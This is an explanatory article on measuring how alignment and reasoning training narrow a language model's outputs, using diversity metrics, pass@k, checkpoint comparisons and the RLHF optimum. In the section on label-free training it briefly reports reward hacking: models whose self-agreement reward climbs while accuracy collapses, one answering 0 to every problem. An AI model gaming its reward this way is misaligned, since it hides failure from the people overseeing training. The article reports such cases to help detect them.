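# Output diversity and pass@k curves as signs that alignment training has narrowed a language model

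## What narrowing means and why it is measured without labels

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so for any question it defines a probability distribution over answers. Each response is one sample from that distribution. Training that makes a model more helpful, or better at reasoning, often concentrates the distribution, so that repeated answers to the same question resemble one another more than they did before. Researchers track this narrowing with two measurements. Output diversity is how much repeated samples from one model on one prompt differ, in wording or meaning. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems.

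Both measurements need many samples, because one answer gives very little information about a distribution. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested Olmo 3, an openly released family of models, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one answer per problem, the base version, which had no post-training, solved 56% and the fully trained reasoning version solved 93%. With sixteen attempts per problem, both solved about 95%. Post-training had mostly made success more reliable on problems the base version could already solve.

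### From base model to assistant

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, about six trillion tokens in the main phase for Olmo 3. The resulting base model continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in the corpus.

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or by other models. For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the examples were about 2.3 million worked solutions, all from two teacher models.

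In many recipes, the next step is preference training, which uses judgements that one answer is better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to people's judgements and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the judgements, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

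Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement with a check of the answer against a key, a test or a program. In a common version, the model produces a group of answers to each problem and the checker scores each answer 1 or 0. The update raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the rest.

All these methods need somebody to supply example answers, judgements or answer keys. Label-free training takes its signal from the model's own outputs instead. Researchers use it partly because labels are expensive and partly because reliable ones become hard to get as models approach or pass human experts. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides label-free rewards into those based on agreement among the model's answers, where the most frequent answer counts as correct, and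 those based on the model's confidence, meaning how much probability it placed on the words it produced.

Label-free methods also exist outside mathematics. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) strengthened the statistical link between written principles and a model's responses without using preference labels or demonstrations. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label data itself. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that obey simple consistency rules (if A is better than B, B is not better than A). They fitted a reward model to such labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, the assistant matched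 a counterpart trained on production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

### The auditing problem

In ordinary training, people use labels to steer the model and to check afterwards whether the steering worked. Label-free training gives up both uses.

Rewarding a model for giving the majority answer measures agreement, which can rise because the model is getting better at the task or because it is settling on a mistake. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the model came to answer 0 to every problem. The reward was a perfect 1.0 because all the answers agreed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty reward signals, describes another majority-vote run in which the accuracy of the sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training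 reward rose.

Researchers knew what had happened in these runs because they had the true answers. When the majority-vote reward differs from the reward that the true answers would have given, He and colleagues treat the gap as a sign that the model is exploiting its reward. The gap is a good warning sign, but computing it requires true answers, which don't exist for some of the tasks that motivate label-free training.

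Training can also change more than accuracy. A hidden side effect here means an unintended change in behaviour that training caused and that neither the training signal nor the standard scores show. There is a theoretical reason to look for a loss of range in particular. He et al. argue that every reward built from a model's own signals ends in sharpening, which moves probability towards answers the model already favours and makes no new ones reachable. If they are right, such a reward narrows the distribution even when training works well. It is unclear how far the benefits outweigh this narrowing, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

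Standard scores miss the shrinkage for a simple reason, which is that they grade outputs one at a time. The creative-writing test in the Olmo 3 study shows the consequence. Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen stories for each of 500 prompts. A judge model preferred the stories of the fully trained Think model to those of the base model in 97.3% of comparisons. Meanwhile the average distance in meaning between two stories on the same prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 means that all the stories have the same meaning. The effective number of different stories among the sixteen fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Each story, read alone, may well be better than what the base model wrote. A reader has to see several from the same prompt to notice that they are nearly the same story. (Karouzos and colleagues treat the judge's verdicts as supplementary, because such judges have known weaknesses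 on creative work. The fall in diversity does not depend on them.)

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement blind to a failure if its value looks normal while the system is failing and no other signal indicates a problem. It distinguishes structural blindness, where no available measurement could expose the failure, from incidental blindness, where a suitable measurement exists but nobody has used it. A per-story score's blindness to narrowing is incidental, since sampling each prompt sixteen times is enough to reveal the narrowing.

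In *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, Pandey (2026) reports that accuracy stayed at 0.86 to 0.88 while the ratio of distinct categories to outputs fell from 0.200 to 0.030. Bajaj cites this as empirical data, but Pandey generated the outputs artificially and fixed the accuracy in advance, so the result shows only that the two measures can diverge. The Olmo 3 stories are evidence that this happens in a trained model.

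### What “label-free” can mean

The word covers three different claims, and confusion between them makes some measurements look cheaper than they are.

"Without labels" can describe the training, as above, where the model learns from its own outputs. This doesn't imply that the evaluation is also done without labels. Wen and colleagues trained without labels but scored their models against benchmark labels and, for the assistant, against a production reward model.

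It can also describe a measurement that uses no labels, such as output diversity. Computing diversity requires prompts, repeated samples and a way to compare the samples, usually a second model that places texts of similar meaning close together. Nobody has to know which answers are good. But diversity doesn't measure quality, so a model that produces sixteen different nonsensical answers scores very well.

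Lastly, it can describe a measurement that uses labels for something, but not for the behaviour the training was meant to change. Pass@k is label-free only in this weaker sense, because it counts correct answers and so needs an answer key, a test suite or some other checker. For example, a developer might train a model on its own judgements of helpfulness. No answer key exists for helpfulness, but keys do exist for old mathematics problems, and pass@k on those problems may show that the model has lost solutions it used to find. If the developer had instead trained the model on mathematics, pass@k on mathematics would not be label-free even in this sense, because it would need the kind of label that the training did without.

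| Measurement | Labels for the trained behaviour | Other requirements | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the trained task | Yes | None | One is enough |
| Quality score from a judge model | No | A judge one can trust | One is enough |
| Output diversity | No | A way to compare texts | Many |
| Pass@k on a different task | No | A key or checker for that task | Many |
| Pass@k on the trained task | Yes | None | Many |

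These requirements limit where each measurement can be used. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on all fifteen of their tasks, including stories, summaries and contested questions of value. They could report pass@16 on only the eight tasks where answers can be checked against a key, a test or a formal rule. The other seven include stories and questions of value, where a loss of range arguably matters most.

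### Comparing two checkpoints

Neither measurement means much as a single number, because nobody knows how diverse sixteen stories ought to be, and pass@16 depends on how hard the problems are. The tester therefore compares two checkpoints (saved states of the same model), one from before a stage of training and one from after it. The earlier checkpoint serves as the reference in place of an answer key. The tester gives both checkpoints the same prompts, draws the same number of samples with the same settings, and attributes the difference to the training in between.

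Sampling settings change the spread of outputs by themselves. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before each draw, and a low temperature makes any model look repetitive. Top-p restricts each draw to the most probable tokens. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. They found that these matched settings lowered the base model's semantic diversity by 11% on average, while supervised fine-tuning on the two teachers' solutions lowered it by 62%. The settings also make the measured fall smaller, because the base model starts out less diverse.

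The "before" checkpoint is easier to get wrong. Olmo 3 has a second version, Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. Its developers trained it from the Think version after Think's own supervised fine-tuning, by which point most of the diversity had gone. After Instruct's supervised fine-tuning, it had regained a median of 40% of what was lost. It still had 38% less semantic diversity than the base model, so comparing it only with the base model would wrongly suggest that this stage of training reduced diversity.

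Base models are also awkward baselines. Rahman and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama, another model family, for their main experiments because the base versions did not reliably follow the required answer format. Some of a base model's variety consists of stray formats, unfinished answers and plain errors, so a drop in diversity after training need not mean that anything useful was lost. Comparing a base model with a later checkpoint also combines the effects of all the training between them, so it cannot separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its data.

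### Narrowing and shift

Narrowing is a fall in semantic diversity or coverage between two checkpoints sampled in the same way. The definition uses semantic diversity because wording can vary while the meaning stays the same. Coverage is the set of problems a model solves, or of distinct correct solutions it finds, within a stated number of samples. Pass@k is the usual estimate of the share of problems solved. Mode collapse is the usual term for a model putting nearly all its probability on one or a few kinds of answer when several would be acceptable.

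A shift changes which outputs are likely without narrowing the distribution. Suppose a model asked for a story chooses among four plots with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If training changes these to 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the distribution has narrowed, and the effective number of plots drops from about 3.6 to 1.2. If training instead reverses the order, so that the rarest plot becomes the most common, the model's behaviour changes a good deal but the spread stays the same. Any measure that uses only the probabilities, ignoring which plot each belongs to, has the same value before and after this reversal.

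Training is often meant to shift a model's responses. Fränken and colleagues print two answers to a question about how to pick a lock. The original model lists tools and steps, while the trained model declines and recommends a locksmith. For their evaluation, they drew one answer per prompt at temperature zero, which selects the most probable continuation at each step. Comparing two such answers shows that the favoured response changed, but not whether other responses became rarer or vanished.

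The two can occur together in measured cases. Karouzos and colleagues include a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, its share of correct programs rose to about 66%, from a base figure that is 1.6% in one of their tables and 18% in another. Probability moved from failing programs to working ones, while the diversity of all its programs rose from 0.411 to 0.439. Among the correct programs alone, diversity fell from 0.123 to 0.071. That last comparison is shaky because it counts only problems with at least two correct programs, and the base model had few of those. It still shows that whether a model appears to have narrowed can depend on which outputs one counts.

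The two parts of the definition, diversity and coverage, can also disagree. On the same problems, the finished Instruct model had a semantic diversity of 0.093, less than a quarter of the base model's, which indicates severe narrowing. Yet coverage, measured by pass@16, rose about sevenfold, from 14.0% to 98.2%.

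## How the diversity of answers is measured

Karouzos and colleagues report a semantic diversity of 0.093 for the Instruct model's programs. This is an average distance between embeddings, one of at least half a dozen diversity measures they could have computed from the same programs. Each measure is computed from K answers that one model gives to one prompt. The measures use different definitions of what makes two answers different, and on some data diversity goes up by one measure and down by another.

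### Counting word sequences

The measures that require the least computation count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n pools the n-grams from all the answers to a prompt and divides the number of different ones by the total. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), for example, computes it over ten answers per prompt.

Long texts reuse common words, so distinct-n falls as answers get longer, even if they are no more alike. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) is meant to correct for this. Suppose the pool holds T n-grams, of which U are different. EAD divides U by the number of different n-grams one would expect from T random draws out of V equally likely ones:

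EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Researchers do not agree on what V should be. Karouzos and colleagues use the size of the model's vocabulary and average the result over n from 1 to 5. *Beyond Surface Alignment* raises the vocabulary size to the power n. When V is far larger than T, the denominator is almost exactly T, and EAD is nearly equal to distinct-n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, raising it to the power n makes V ten billion for pairs of tokens, so the length correction disappears for everything except single tokens. Using the vocabulary size itself doesn't correct much either, since it raises the score by only about 8% for a pool of 15,000 n-grams. Real text repeats itself far more than random draws do, so length still has some effect on the score under both conventions.

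A bigger problem is that n-grams measure only wording. On the Olmo 3 stories, which became much more alike in meaning, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80. EAD alone would suggest that post-training more than tripled the diversity of the stories. Karouzos and colleagues take the rise to mean that the trained model uses varied phrasing for the same content. Some of the rise may instead come from less repetition within each story. Base models are prone to loops, and because EAD pools all the n-grams, repetition within a story lowers the score just as much as repetition between stories.

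### Comparing answers in pairs

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. The usual measure of semantic diversity is the mean pairwise cosine distance, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs of K answers. A value of 0 means all the vectors point the same way, and a value near 1 means the answers have little in common.

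A single vector combines topic, style, format and content, so the distance doesn't show which of them varied. It can also miss small but important differences. Two solutions to the same math problem lie close together even if they end in different numbers. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the Think model's chain of reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 percentage points, but the mean distance between its answers barely changed (0.051 and 0.052).

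Their entailment score did rise, from 0.70 to 0.87, which they attribute to a greater variety of wrong answers. The score comes from a classifier that takes two sentences and estimates the probability that one entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of answers, they subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment and average the result over both directions. They then subtract the mean over all pairs from 1. Answers that entail one another score near 0, logically unrelated answers score near 1, and a score above 1 means that contradiction is more probable than entailment on average.

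The classifier was trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues match longer answers sentence by sentence, in order. An extra opening sentence in one answer therefore misaligns every later comparison. A high score can also be hard to interpret. On contested questions of value, the Think model scored above 1, but the researchers could not tell whether its answers expressed a plurality of views or were incoherent. They don't apply this measure to programs, since entailment between programs makes little sense.

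### Counting different answers

A third approach is to group the answers into clusters with the same meaning and look at the cluster sizes. Semantic entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the clusters, where p is the fraction of answers in each cluster. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and with sixteen answers it cannot exceed 4 bits.

Answers can be clustered using an entailment classifier, a threshold on embedding distance, or labels. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had a language model label each story on eight attributes, including location, genre and the main character's name. They computed the entropy of each attribute and averaged the results. Labels are useful because they show which attributes became less varied. For instance, a model may keep varying the location but give every main character the same name.

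The Vendi Score measures the diversity of K answers without grouping them into clusters. It divides the K × K table of similarities between answers by K, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. The result is an effective number of dissimilar answers, from 1 (all identical) to K (all unrelated).

Suppose sixteen answers fall into clusters of 8, 4, 2 and 2 before training, and of 15 and 1 afterwards. Let similarity be 1 within a cluster and 0 across clusters. Before training, the cluster shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. With these similarities, the non-zero eigenvalues are the cluster shares, so the Vendi Score is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. Of the 120 pairs, 28 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 36 lie within a cluster, leaving 84 across clusters, so the mean distance is 84/120 = 0.70. After training, only the 15 pairs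 that include the single answer in its own cluster have a non-zero distance.

| Measure | Before (8, 4, 2, 2) | After (15, 1) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 1.75 bits | 0.34 bits | 81% |
| Effective number (Vendi Score) | 3.4 | 1.3 | 62% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.70 | 0.125 | 82% |
| All answers in one cluster? | No | No | None |

The same change is a fall of 50%, 62% or 82%, depending on the measure. The effective number falls less partly because it cannot go below 1. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same measure.

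The measures can also rank two sets of answers differently. Sixteen answers that split 8 and 8 have a mean distance of 0.53 and an effective number of 2. If eleven answers agree and the other five are each unique, the mean distance is almost the same, at 0.54, but the effective number is 3.1. Mean distance depends mostly on the large clusters, while entropy gives more weight to rare answers. If training removes rare answers first, the loss will show more strongly in entropy than in mean distance.

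Real embeddings don't separate answers this cleanly, because answers to one prompt share a topic and so have some similarity even when their meanings are quite different. If similarity were 0.9 within clusters and 0.5 across them, the mean distance in the example would fall from 0.38 to 0.15, a drop of 61% rather than the 82% in the clean version. The Vendi Score is affected too when it uses the same embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues point out that agreement between the two measures is therefore expected and doesn't count as independent confirmation.

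The last row of the table gives the single-cluster rate, the share of prompts whose samples all fall in one cluster. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On 40% of them, all ten answers formed one cluster. The rate is easy to interpret, and it matters to anyone who treats disagreement among samples as a sign of uncertainty, because samples in a single cluster show no disagreement. But it misses any narrowing that leaves more than one cluster. For example, if a prompt's 16 samples go from four clusters to two, with 15 samples in one and 1 in the other, the rate doesn't change.

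### Why token-level entropy is not a substitute

Token-level entropy is the entropy of a model's next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens of an answer. It takes almost no extra compute and is a convenient proxy for diversity because it needs neither repeated samples nor an embedding model.

The trouble is that it mixes uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it. If each text has one definite meaning, the entropy of the whole text splits exactly:

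H(text) = H(meaning) + H(text given meaning)

The expected token entropies add up to the entropy of the whole response, which equals the entropy of its meaning plus the entropy of its wording given that meaning. Semantic diversity concerns only the entropy of the meaning. A model that always recommends the same car but phrases the recommendation freely could have an entropy of 1 bit per token and a semantic entropy of 0. A model that opens with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, then follows a fixed script of 199 tokens for each opposing answer, has a semantic entropy of 1 bit but an average token entropy of 0.005 bits.

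Liu measured both token entropy and response diversity along a series of checkpoints based on Mistral-7B, an open model. From the base model to the one trained with DPO, average token entropy fell from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, or 66% of the base value (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The single-cluster rate rose only from 0% to 4%, so Liu overstates the result in describing it as token entropy surviving while response diversity collapses. A better example is an analysis Liu cites in which RLVR raised token-level entropy while entropy over the final answers fell.

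### One prompt or many

Karouzos and colleagues compute each measure separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. Pooling the answers to 500 story prompts before computing a measure would mostly measure how much the prompts differ.

Diversity across prompts is measured separately, by taking one answer to each of many prompts and comparing how similar those answers are. A model that offers the same sixteen plots for every prompt has high diversity per prompt but low diversity across prompts. The opposite is true of a model that always gives the same story for a given prompt but a different story for each new prompt. Karouzos and colleagues note that Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced both kinds of diversity.

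The sixteen samples might stand for sixteen people, or for one person who answers sixteen times. A plain average over the samples cannot distinguish these cases, so a high score may reflect a range of views or a single unsettled one. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) separated the two. It simulated 150 subjects with each model, asked which colour they associate with each of 199 words, and drew two answers from each subject. It then compared the distance between a subject's own two answers with the distance between different subjects' answers. If the distances are equal, the subjects are interchangeable and the variation is noise. In people, the distance between subjects is larger, and no model came close to the human gap.

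### Keeping the comparison fair

Several things besides training can change the score. The most familiar are the sampling settings, which affect some measures more than others. In the Olmo 3 study, matching the settings lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11%, its EAD by 18% and its entailment score by only 3%. On one set of news summaries the embedding distance rose by 10%, probably because the developers' recommended top-p of 0.7, which restricts each draw to a smaller share of the distribution, offsets their higher temperature. Because temperature and top-p can have opposite effects on diversity, there is good reason to report results at a range of settings. Liu did so and found a single-cluster rate of 62% at a temperature of 0.3 and 38% at 1.5.

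A high enough temperature makes a model's text incoherent. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model converse freely over hundreds of rounds. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary of Phi-4, a small open model, by about 36, but the semantic distance between independent conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. A count of distinct words would have shown a large gain in diversity even though the conversations had become more similar in meaning. The setting differs from repeated answers to one prompt, but word counts can mislead in the same way there.

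Nonsense can also increase embedding distance. Kong and colleagues tried thirteen ways of restoring diversity, and only reinforcement learning that rewarded diversity directly produced a statistically significant rise in the distance between conversations. When they read the transcripts, they found that the conversations had degenerated into repetitive, often nonsensical sequences that differed from one conversation to the next, and they did not count the result as a success. Stray formats and errors in a base model's output may likewise inflate its measured diversity. Scoring quality separately, or measuring diversity only among acceptable answers, would help guard against this.

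Answer length can also make diversity scores misleading. Karouzos and colleagues report that length does not predict diversity across their tasks. Answers on GSM8K and TruthfulQA averaged 137 and 142 words, yet their mean semantic diversity was 0.128 and 0.262. Tasks therefore differ in diversity for reasons other than length, but two checkpoints with different typical lengths may still not be comparable on the same task. Many embedding models also cut off long inputs, so the distance between two 700-word stories may reflect only their openings.

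The prompt format is harder to match between base and tuned models. Developers train assistants, but not base models, to expect a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's turn and the model's. Springer and colleagues gave base models the words "Once upon a time" to continue and asked the instruction-tuned models for a story that begins with them. This difference in format could affect the comparison, since Karouzos and colleagues cite work in which chat templates themselves reduced diversity. To test whether other prompting would close the gap, Springer and colleagues had the tuned models brainstorm ideas first, or write several stories in one context with an instruction to vary them. The second method raised diversity, but a substantial gap remained under both. Format is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though it could explain part of it.

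The choice of embedding model and threshold matters at least as much. Liu's figure of 40% comes from clustering answers by the pairs of adjacent words they share. Clustering the same answers by embedding similarity gives 79%, because it groups paraphrases that share few word pairs. Liu also used two embedding models with the same similarity threshold, 0.85, and got single-cluster rates of 78% and 92%. The same threshold is evidently stricter in some embedding spaces than in others, and none of these figures is the true rate.

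The measured fall in diversity can depend heavily on how answers are represented. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base and Instruct models' correct programs on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Diversity was 70% lower for the Instruct model than for the base model when measured with a general-purpose embedding model, 62% lower with an embedding model built for code, and 25% lower when they compared the programs' syntax trees directly.

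Finally, small samples can miss rare answers. If a model gives some answer 5% of the time, sixteen samples will miss it 44% of the time. The single-cluster rate is especially sensitive to sample size. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will show a single cluster in 73% of three-sample draws but only 35% of ten-sample draws. In Liu's data the rate fell less steeply, from 46% with three samples to 40% with ten, which suggests that on many questions the model almost never gives a different answer.

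### NoveltyBench and the Artificial Hivemind study

Benchmarks fix many of these choices in advance. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,100 prompts with many acceptable answers. They wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle", and selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They drew ten answers per prompt from each of twenty then-current models, at a temperature of 1.

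The benchmark treats two answers as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so the same plot with new character names does not count. The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of answers by this standard and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group, and the answer starts a new group if none matches. The diversity score is the number of groups among k answers.

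A second score, utility, also accounts for answer quality. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, but an answer in the same class as an earlier one scores zero. Later answers count for less, to model a user who asks for each further answer with probability 0.8.

Most large models produced few different answers. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 classes out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74. But Llama-3.2-1B had a utility of only 2.81, below the 3.39 of Llama-3.1-405B, which averaged 3.20 classes, so much of the small model's variety was evidently not useful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models within a family are often less diverse. The trend is real but uneven, and the Llama models they compare come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

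Eight of the researchers answered the 100 handwritten prompts as a human baseline. They expected to be an unusually homogeneous group, yet their answers were more diverse than those of most models. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers printed in the paper. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since Zhang and colleagues concede that users may want a consistent recommendation and that any one person would probably repeat the same answer. When three leading models were shown their earlier answers and asked for a different one, they roughly matched the human baseline. Those models could therefore still produce the alternatives, but were unlikely to do so when given the prompt alone.

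NoveltyBench's weak point is its classifier, whose accuracy on 100 held-out pairs was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. Errors at that rate can make the class counts too high or too low. The benchmark covers models that had already gone through post-training, so its results alone cannot show that post-training caused low diversity.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examines how much different models give the same answers, as well as how much one model repeats itself. It introduces Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended queries from real users, for this purpose. It also tests whether paraphrasing a query changes the result.

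Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) seriously challenge the strongest claims of *Artificial Hivemind* in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They re-examined its best-known example, in which responses to a request for a metaphor about time supposedly fall into two clusters. They labeled each response by what it compares time to, and neither these labels nor several other analyses supported the two-cluster description. They also object that *Artificial Hivemind* judges similarity against responses to unrelated prompts, because any two answers to the same question will look alike by that standard. They argue that much of the reported homogeneity is just what answers to the same prompt have in common, although they still found some beyond that. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

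This objection is weaker when comparing two checkpoints, because both answer the same prompts. Sharing a prompt makes the answers from each checkpoint more similar, which may shrink the measured difference between the checkpoints, as in the worked example, but does not create one.

### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant's 2021 study is the usual starting point for validating diversity metrics. According to Zhang and colleagues, it showed that automatic metrics often correlate poorly with people's judgements of diversity in content. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) instead cites the study as a warning that people's judgements of diversity often mix variety with quality, and therefore uses a language model's ratings as its standard. This avoids the cost of human ratings, but it means that automatic metrics are validated against another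 automatic judgement.

Embeddings have done better in later comparisons. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), embedding diversity had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the majority verdict of human annotators, compared with 0.64 for vocabulary diversity, 0.59 for NoveltyBench's score, and 0.26 for a measure based on how well the texts compress. Within single task categories, however, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.82 for embedding diversity and from 0.13 to 0.73 for NoveltyBench's score. The overall correlation for embeddings is higher than in all but one category, plausibly because it also reflects large differences between kinds of task. Those differences are absent when a tester compares two checkpoints on the same task, so the correlations within categories are the better guide for that purpose.

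Language models that judge diversity directly have been tested less. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compares such a judge's scores with people's on 18 prompts and describes them as highly correlated. The judge and the people preferred the same system on most prompts, but the correlation calculated from the 18 published pairs of scores is only about 0.4. These results support the judge's choice of the more diverse system, but the correlation is too weak to show on which prompts the difference is large.

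*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) notes that there has been little discussion of whether n-gram, embedding and judge-based measures agree. The existing evidence often comes from small studies. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories on 30 prompts for each of three training methods. The paper's own diversity reward matched their ranking of the methods better than cosine distance did. The raters found one method less diverse than its automatic score had suggested, which the paper tentatively attributes to a reluctance to call a set diverse when the stories are poor.

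If that explanation is right, it particularly affects comparisons with base models. Human raters would mark down a base model's diversity because its texts are worse, so their ratings would understate how much training narrowed the model. Embedding distance can overstate the narrowing by counting the base model's failures as variety.

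## What preference training does to diversity

Preference training raises the probability of some answers at the expense of others, so some loss of diversity is unavoidable, though its size is less obvious. In theory, the standard objective can turn a slight preference into near-certainty. Researchers have measured large losses in real models, but in some models most of the loss came before preference training.

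### The objective and its optimum

In RLHF, developers look for the model π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers y that π produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

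Without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. As Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, this is true even if several answers tie for first place, because a model that always gives the same one of them earns as much as a model that varies. With the penalty, there is exactly one optimum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

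Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof that rewrites the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. DPO has the same optimum.

For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

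Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and A's reward is higher by 1. At β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. At β = 0.1, they are 0.99997 and 0.00003, and only about one in 2,000 sets of sixteen samples would include B. If B's reward were higher by 1 instead, B's probability at the same β would be 0.99993, so the distribution would narrow about as much. If the rewards are equal, the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 whatever β is.

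Only the reward gap divided by β matters, so a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 0.1. The optimum is therefore very sensitive to small reward errors. If a reward model mistakenly scores two equally good answers 0.1 apart, the lower-scoring one can disappear as completely as if people had strongly disliked it.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) work out what this formula implies when people disagree. RLHF reward models and DPO both usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If a share p of raters prefers A, the fitted reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Putting this gap into the formula multiplies the reference odds by

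(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and at β = 0.1 the optimal model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other splits, assuming the reference model assigns equal probability to the two answers.

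| Raters who prefer A | Probability of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split, but at the values developers use, it tends to give nearly all the probability to the answer most raters prefer.

Slocum and colleagues also apply this to harmless variety, such as the choice between two synonyms. They say the optimal model would use one of the words nearly all the time. This isn't quite true when raters are exactly indifferent, because equal rewards don't change the odds, but a finite set of judgements rarely produces an exact tie. If a hundred raters choose at random, they will split at least as unevenly as 55 to 45 more than a third of the time. At β = 0.1, a 55 to 45 split is enough to raise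 one word's probability to 88%. Real reward models pool evidence from many prompts, so some of this noise should average out.

Amplifying the majority can also be useful. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgements about assistant answers, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. If so, exaggerating the majority view reduces the error, much as a vote would. But mistakes and real differences of opinion can't be told apart in the recorded preferences, so the formula amplifies the majority in both cases.

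Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy called Soft Preference Learning, which splits the KL penalty into two parts. A KL divergence is a cross-entropy, which here measures how unlikely the new model's answers are under the reference model, minus the new model's own entropy. Standard training gives both parts the same coefficient. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy a separate coefficient, α, so developers can encourage more variety without tying the model more closely to the reference. With α = 1, the optimum represents raters' preferences in proportion, weighted by the reference model. In their experiments, an α between the standard value and 1 worked best, because quality fell when α was too high.

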